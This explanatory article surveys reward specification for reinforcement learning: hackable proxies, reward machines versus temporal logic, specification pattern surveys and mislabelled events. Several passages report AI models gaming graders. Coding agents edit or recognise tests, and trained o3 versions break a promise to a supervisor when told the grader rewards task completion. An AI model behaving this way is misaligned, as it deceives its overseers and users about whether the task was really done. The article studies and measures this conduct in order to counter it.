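If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies usually exist. Suppose a homeowner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, and a robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more.

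*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition that Skalse and colleagues gave for such a proxy to exist for a finite set of policies. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two policies visit different situations, but with just two policies, a non-trivial proxy can only rank them in the same order as the true reward or in the opposite order.

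The impossibility result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, as long as those policies may act at random. But an agent won't necessarily hack a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts policies that training is unlikely to find. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

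None of this depends on undecidability. The theorems concern environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. This covers ordinary reward machines once the machine's state is included in the environment's state. If both rewards are written down, linear algebra is enough to check whether they rank all policies identically. Designers can't run this check because they don't have the true reward written down.

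### Models that follow the grader

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns what the designers want. A model might learn to do the task as intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the designers intended.

In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI described a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, textbooks and news reports. For one copy, these said that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that the users or the developer preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The measure is

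grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does)

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap. One that follows the users or the developer has a negative one.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little. So the models were becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular.

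In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues measured how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

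The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it had learned the opposite. In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the reverse of what the grader rewarded.

The researchers also tested the method on a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward hack. Its grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This supports the method, although the size of the trend in o3 varied between tests, and models that have had safety training may behave differently.

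Even a perfect checker for rewards couldn't distinguish two models that earn the same reward on every training task for different reasons, because the difference isn't in the reward. This difference also makes flaws in the reward more serious, since a model whose goal is to do the task properly may ignore a loophole in the grader, while one whose goal is to satisfy the grader will use it.

### Rules that designers can write down

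Designers can write down some of what people want, though nobody can write down all of it. Großmann accepts this for narrow goals, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. "Never change the tests", "never read the answers" and "never delete backups" are also rules of this kind, and in most of the cases with short counterexamples, the agent broke such a rule.

Enforcing the rules reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped them from editing the tests. It didn't stop them from writing code that recognised the test inputs, because the rule only covered editing.

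*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to measurement. It plants known loopholes in each task and checks every action with a program that records whether the agent uses one. This record is exact, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent cheated. The program can't detect the use of loopholes that the designers didn't list.

All these checks cover one attempt at a time, which is easy even for expressive rewards. Decidability matters again when designers want a guarantee about every possible attempt. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for an empty condition such as "ensures true". A simple text search can find those words, but a model could write a long condition that is also always true, and no algorithm can recognise every such condition in a language as expressive as Dafny's.

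Undecidability could affect a real reward. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that will manage a company's disk space every night for years, and the designers want to reward only programs that never delete a backup. They can test each submission, but a test on a half-empty disk won't reveal that a program deletes backups when the disk is full. As with forbidden rewards, no algorithm can determine for every submission whether it will ever delete a backup.

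The designers could run submissions without permission to delete backups, which enforces the rule without proof. If the program needs that permission, for example to remove backups after their legal retention period, the designers could require each submission to include a proof that it deletes nothing else. Some safe programs would then earn no reward because the agent couldn't prove them safe. How many depends largely on the language the agent writes them in.

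## What restricted languages cost

A restricted language lets algorithms answer the basic questions about every reward written in it, but designers have to write some rewards at greater length and can't write others at all.

### Longer specifications

Donnelly and colleagues tested what a more expressive language adds, using a grid of lettered squares. Square A shows a number N between 1 and 10. The agent has to read N, visit B, then C, and then make N visits to D. Their specification stores N in a variable and subtracts 1 at each visit to D, so its length is the same for every N.

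Donnelly and colleagues compared the new specification with counting reward automata they built for values of N up to 3. On those values, agents with the new specification learned faster than agents that combined a counting automaton with standard learning, but slower than those that also learned from imagined steps. For N above 3, the agents with counting automata failed. Their counters could hold larger numbers, but an automaton reads events from a finite list, and this list had no event for "A shows 4". Donnelly and colleagues chose the limit of 3 arbitrarily, and they point out that any fixed limit causes the same failure above it.

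If designers know that N never exceeds 10, an ordinary reward machine can specify the whole task. It needs 31 working states, one to start and ten for each of the three stages that follow (waiting for B, waiting for C and counting visits to D), and a short program can generate them. The experiments used only finitely many monitor states, because standard table-based learning isn't guaranteed to converge with infinitely many. The more expressive language therefore gave the designers a shorter specification that they could reuse for other limits, but a reward machine could also have handled the task.

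The agent benefits less from this than the designers do. If A shows 11, the specification still gives the right rewards, but an agent that learns from a table has no entries for that number and has to practise again.

Donnelly and colleagues also compare how specifications grow when the right behaviour depends on a threshold. In the tool room, the robot might have to shut the cabinet if it took fewer than M tools and lock it if it took M or more. Their language compares the stored count with M directly, so the specification stays the same size for every M. A reward machine needs a separate state for each count up to M. They conclude that counting automata need M branches as well, because the zero test gives the same result for 3 and 300.

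A counting automaton can avoid this growth by counting down. Bester and colleagues' definition lets a transition add any fixed amount to a counter, so the first "take" can add M − 1, and each later "take" can subtract 1 until the counter reaches zero. The robot should then lock the cabinet if the counter is at zero and shut it otherwise. With M = 3, the counter is at 1 after the robot takes two tools and at 0 after it takes three. The automaton has the same few states for every M and only one counter, so algorithms can still determine whether any trace earns a reward.

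### What people ask for

The cost of a restriction also depends on how often people need what it excludes. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including hardware, avionics, databases and operating systems. They sorted them into patterns, and 511 (92%) fitted one. The examples in this table are from the tool room:

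| Pattern | Example | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Every "take" is followed by a "return" | 245 |
| Universality | The alarm stays on throughout | 119 |
| Absence | The robot never drops a tool | 85 |
| Existence | The robot shuts the cabinet at some point | 26 |
| Precedence | The robot doesn't take a tool before someone asks for one | 26 |
| Chains of several events | A request and then a "take" are followed by a "return" and then a "shut" | 9 |
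| Bounded existence | The robot opens the cabinet at most twice | 1 |
| No pattern | | 44 |

A finite automaton can check every pattern in the table. Only one of the 555 specifications limited how many times something could happen, and the limit was a fixed number.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the specifications came from people who used finite-state verification tools. Someone who wanted to require equal numbers of two events, with no upper limit, couldn't have written that for such a tool and may not have tried. The survey also suggests that the available notation influences what people write. Among specifications by the researchers and their associates, the share that applied to only part of a run rose from 5% to 33% after the researchers had developed the patterns.

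Dwyer and colleagues' original catalogue of patterns lacked time constraints, which *Real-Time Specification Patterns and Tools* (2013) adds. Its method runs ordinary temporal-logic checks on the system combined with an observer that tracks the timing, so adding deadlines didn't require a language that tools can't check.

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, did similar work for mobile robots. They built a catalogue of 22 patterns from 245 requirements in robotics papers, then tested it on 436 requirements in ordinary language, nearly all from projects built with a tool called Spectra. The catalogue could express 370 of them, and 47 of the 66 it couldn't express came from a single project. Three of the patterns count visits to a place ("at most", "at least" and "exactly" n times), but n is fixed in advance and the formula gets longer as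 n grows.

They also report that their patterns cover 1,154 of 1,251 formal specifications. The first pass matched only 424 of the 1,216 that came from Spectra, and most of the remaining coverage came from adding new variants and rewriting formulas. All 1,251 were already in temporal logic or translated directly into it, so this figure can't show how often people need something that temporal logic can't express.

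These surveys support using restricted languages for rules about which events happen and in what order. They give little evidence about how often people need unlimited counting. Some plausible requirements do need it, such as "over its lifetime, the robot returns at least 95% of the tools it takes". A finite automaton can't check this if the lifetime has no fixed limit, but an automaton with one counter can. The counter goes up by 1 for each tool returned and down by 19 for each tool kept, and the control state records whether the total is positive or negative.

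### Losses that a stronger language does not repair

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms for specifying an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs and found that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, but largely leave tractability to later work.

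Reward machines and temporal logic each express objectives that the other can't, so designers can't rank them on a single scale and choose the weakest. Suppose a robot runs forever and has a small fixed chance of dropping a tool each day. It will almost certainly drop one eventually, so the temporal-logic objective "never drop a tool" gives it a value of 0, compared with 1 for a robot that never drops anything. A discounted reward machine can't produce this jump, because a small enough change in the policy changes the expected return only slightly. A temporal-logic formula, however, is either true or false on each trace, so if chance plays no part, it can't rank returning every tool first, returning most of them second and returning none third.

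The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the environment's current state, so it leaves out the usual setup, in which the agent also observes the reward machine's state.

Some objectives cannot be expressed in any language that scores traces and averages the scores, even one that can run any program. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study objectives that combine several rewards, such as maximising the lowest of their expected values. They prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce such a combination only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum.

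A small example shows why memory doesn't help here. Suppose a robot can deliver one tool, either to workshop A or to workshop B, and the designers rank policies by the expected deliveries to the worse-served workshop:

| Policy | Expected deliveries to A | Expected deliveries to B | Worse-served workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

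The designers prefer the coin toss. But its expected score under any reward program is the average of the two possible traces' scores, so it can't be higher than both.

Memory does help with risk aversion. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to a 50% chance of 11. Maximising an ordinary reward means taking the gamble, which is worth 5.5 on average. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no other ordinary reward can apply the usual risk-averse formulas to the total return on every possible trace. A reward with memory can keep track of the total and give its square root at the end, which makes the certain 5 worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. A reward machine has enough memory for this if only a limited number of totals can occur.

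Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A trace records where the robot went, but not whether it could have gone back. If the designers know the building, they can penalise the robot for entering places with no way back. But no single ordinary reward works for every building, and a more powerful language applied to the same trace doesn't help, because the trace still doesn't show whether the robot could have returned.

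Specialised learning methods can handle some of these objectives. Skalse and Abate leave open how much designers lose by approximating them with ordinary rewards. Using an unrestricted language wouldn't let designers express the coin toss or the way back objectives either.

### Labels that nobody has verified

A proof about a reward specification takes the specification's events as given. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) proves that its reward monitors compute exactly the value that a temporal-logic formula assigns to a trace. The method relies on a labelling function, and the theorem does not establish whether the labels are true.

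The errors can add up quickly. Suppose a camera has an independent 1% chance of missing each event, and the robot takes 20 tools, returns all 20 and shuts the cabinet. The camera has a 0.99⁴¹, or about 66%, chance of recording all 41 events. If it misses exactly one, the robot gets no reward under the one-counter tool reward, even though it returned every tool.

Now suppose the robot returns only 19 of the 20 tools. If the camera misses one "take" event and records everything else, the counts match and the robot gets the full reward. This happens with probability 20 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹, or about 14%. A robot that learns to take a tool while its arm blocks the camera can cause such a miss far more often. As with the faulty return sensor, the proof about the automaton would still hold.

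Expressive rewards also have this problem because they need labels too, but restricted languages can make it worse. Designers may move whatever the language can't express into the labelling function. For example, the robot's software might report the number of tools out. If that software can be any program, the undecidable questions are now about the software instead of the reward specification.

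Olivieri and colleagues criticise the usual practice of treating the labelling function as a black box, which they consider error-prone and hard to reuse. In their warehouse example, a robot has to be near a given position and carry an object that has the right identity number and weighs less than 10. With yes-or-no events, somebody has to write code to calculate the distance and look up the object's weight in an inventory database. Olivieri and colleagues instead write these conditions into the formulas, where a reader can check them, but the position and weight still come from sensors and databases.

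Checking that a reward machine receives the right events takes little work when software produces them directly, as when an operating system logs that a program opened a file. It takes much more work when a neural network has to recognise events in images or text, because the network is usually harder to verify than the reward machine itself.

### Approximations that miss the intent

Designers who force a task into a weak language may specify a different task. If the language can't count tools, a designer might use the most common pattern in Dwyer and colleagues' survey and require that every "take" is eventually followed by a "return". A robot that takes ten tools, returns one and shuts the cabinet satisfies this rule, because the single return comes after all ten takes. Dwyer and colleagues warn that such patterns don't guarantee a one-to-one match between the two events.

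The designer could also require the robot to return each tool before taking another. No robot could then keep a tool and earn the reward, but the rule would also exclude any job that needs a hammer and a chisel at the same time. A reward machine with a limit of ten tools is closer to the intent, though a robot that needs twelve will fail its job or learn to do it with ten. If designers have to approximate, a rule that is too strict is easier to detect than one that is too loose, because robots that return their tools stop earning rewards. A loose rule may go unnoticed until somebody checks for missing tools.

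Wrong specifications are also common when the language could have expressed the right one. Menghi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen before the office. An expert might write

F( kitchen ∧ F office )

where F means "at some point from now on". A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula. The correct version adds that the robot stays out of the office until it has reached the kitchen, which the same logic can express.

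In their test on 436 requirements, two of the language's designers independently translated each requirement into patterns. At least one of them found 102 requirements ambiguous. For 268 others, both thought that the meaning was clear and that the catalogue could express it, yet they chose different patterns for 156 (58%). Some of these patterns may be equivalent, but even the designers often disagreed about how to use the language. Dwyer and colleagues also found about ten specifications in their collection that were clearly wrong.

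Designers sometimes change a reward because the exact version is hard to learn from. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that yes-or-no specifications often give feedback only once the agent has completed the whole task. The tool reward, for instance, gives nothing until the robot shuts the cabinet. If the designers add 0.1 for each returned tool to speed up learning, the robot can earn more by taking tools it doesn't need and putting them back.

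Adalat and Belardinelli instead measure how well a trace satisfies a formula, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their experiments, agents with these graded rewards did at least as well as agents with yes-or-no rewards, and better in some environments. But a graded reward changes the task. If returning nine tools out of ten scores 0.9, a robot gains only 0.1 by fetching the tenth, so it may leave that tool behind if it is hard to reach.

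### Rewards for language models

Developers of language models mostly get rewards from automatic answer checks such as test suites, from learned reward models, and from language models acting as judges. Few of these are specifications that anyone could translate into a reward machine.

Restricted languages are most useful for rules about how a coding agent behaves while it works. The Qwen Team uses a monitor to enforce such rules. A rule such as "no reward if the agent has changed the tests or read the answers" fits in a reward machine with three working states: tests not yet passed, tests passed, and disqualified. An algorithm can check that no trace with a forbidden event earns a reward, and designers lose nothing by writing this rule in such a simple language.

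The event "tests passed" still covers only finitely many inputs, and no restriction on the reward machine can change that. Designers who want a guarantee for all inputs must instead restrict what the agent submits, for example by requiring a proof with each program.

Learned reward models score qualities such as helpfulness or style, which nobody knows how to write as an automaton. Replacing such a model with a restricted specification would lose most of what the developers wanted to measure. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods for learning rewards assume that the reward depends only on the latest step. This assumption matters little when a reward model reads a whole conversation, because the history is part of its input. It could matter for an agent that works for days and leaves a record too long for the model to read. A small reward machine could then carry facts such as "has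 read the answers" from one part of the record to the next.

A model judge can serve as a labelling function. Suppose it answers ten yes-or-no questions about a response, and a written rule turns the answers into a reward. There are only 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so designers can check the rule on every one. They can't check the judge on every possible response, and training may exploit its mistakes. The reward also can't account for anything designers didn't think to ask about, such as whether a response mentions goblins.

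### When a restriction is worth its cost

Restricting the language makes most sense when designers need many rewards or revise them often, especially if a language model writes them. Designers can then run the same algorithms on every version without needing a new proof each time. Restriction also makes more sense when the events come from reliable software and every count has a natural limit.

Restricting the language is less useful when an expert writes a single reward by hand and can prove it correct, since the proof gives the same assurance in any language. The restriction can do harm if it leads designers to replace the task with a similar one that is easier to write. If a task depends on two unlimited counts that change independently, designers should keep both counters and look for a proof about that particular reward.

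Designers can also use a restricted language for only part of the reward. With a filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose, only the firm rules need such a language, and any program or neural network can compute the rest. In the tool room, a learned model could score how carefully the robot handles the tools, while a one-counter automaton withholds that score until the robot has returned as many tools as it took.
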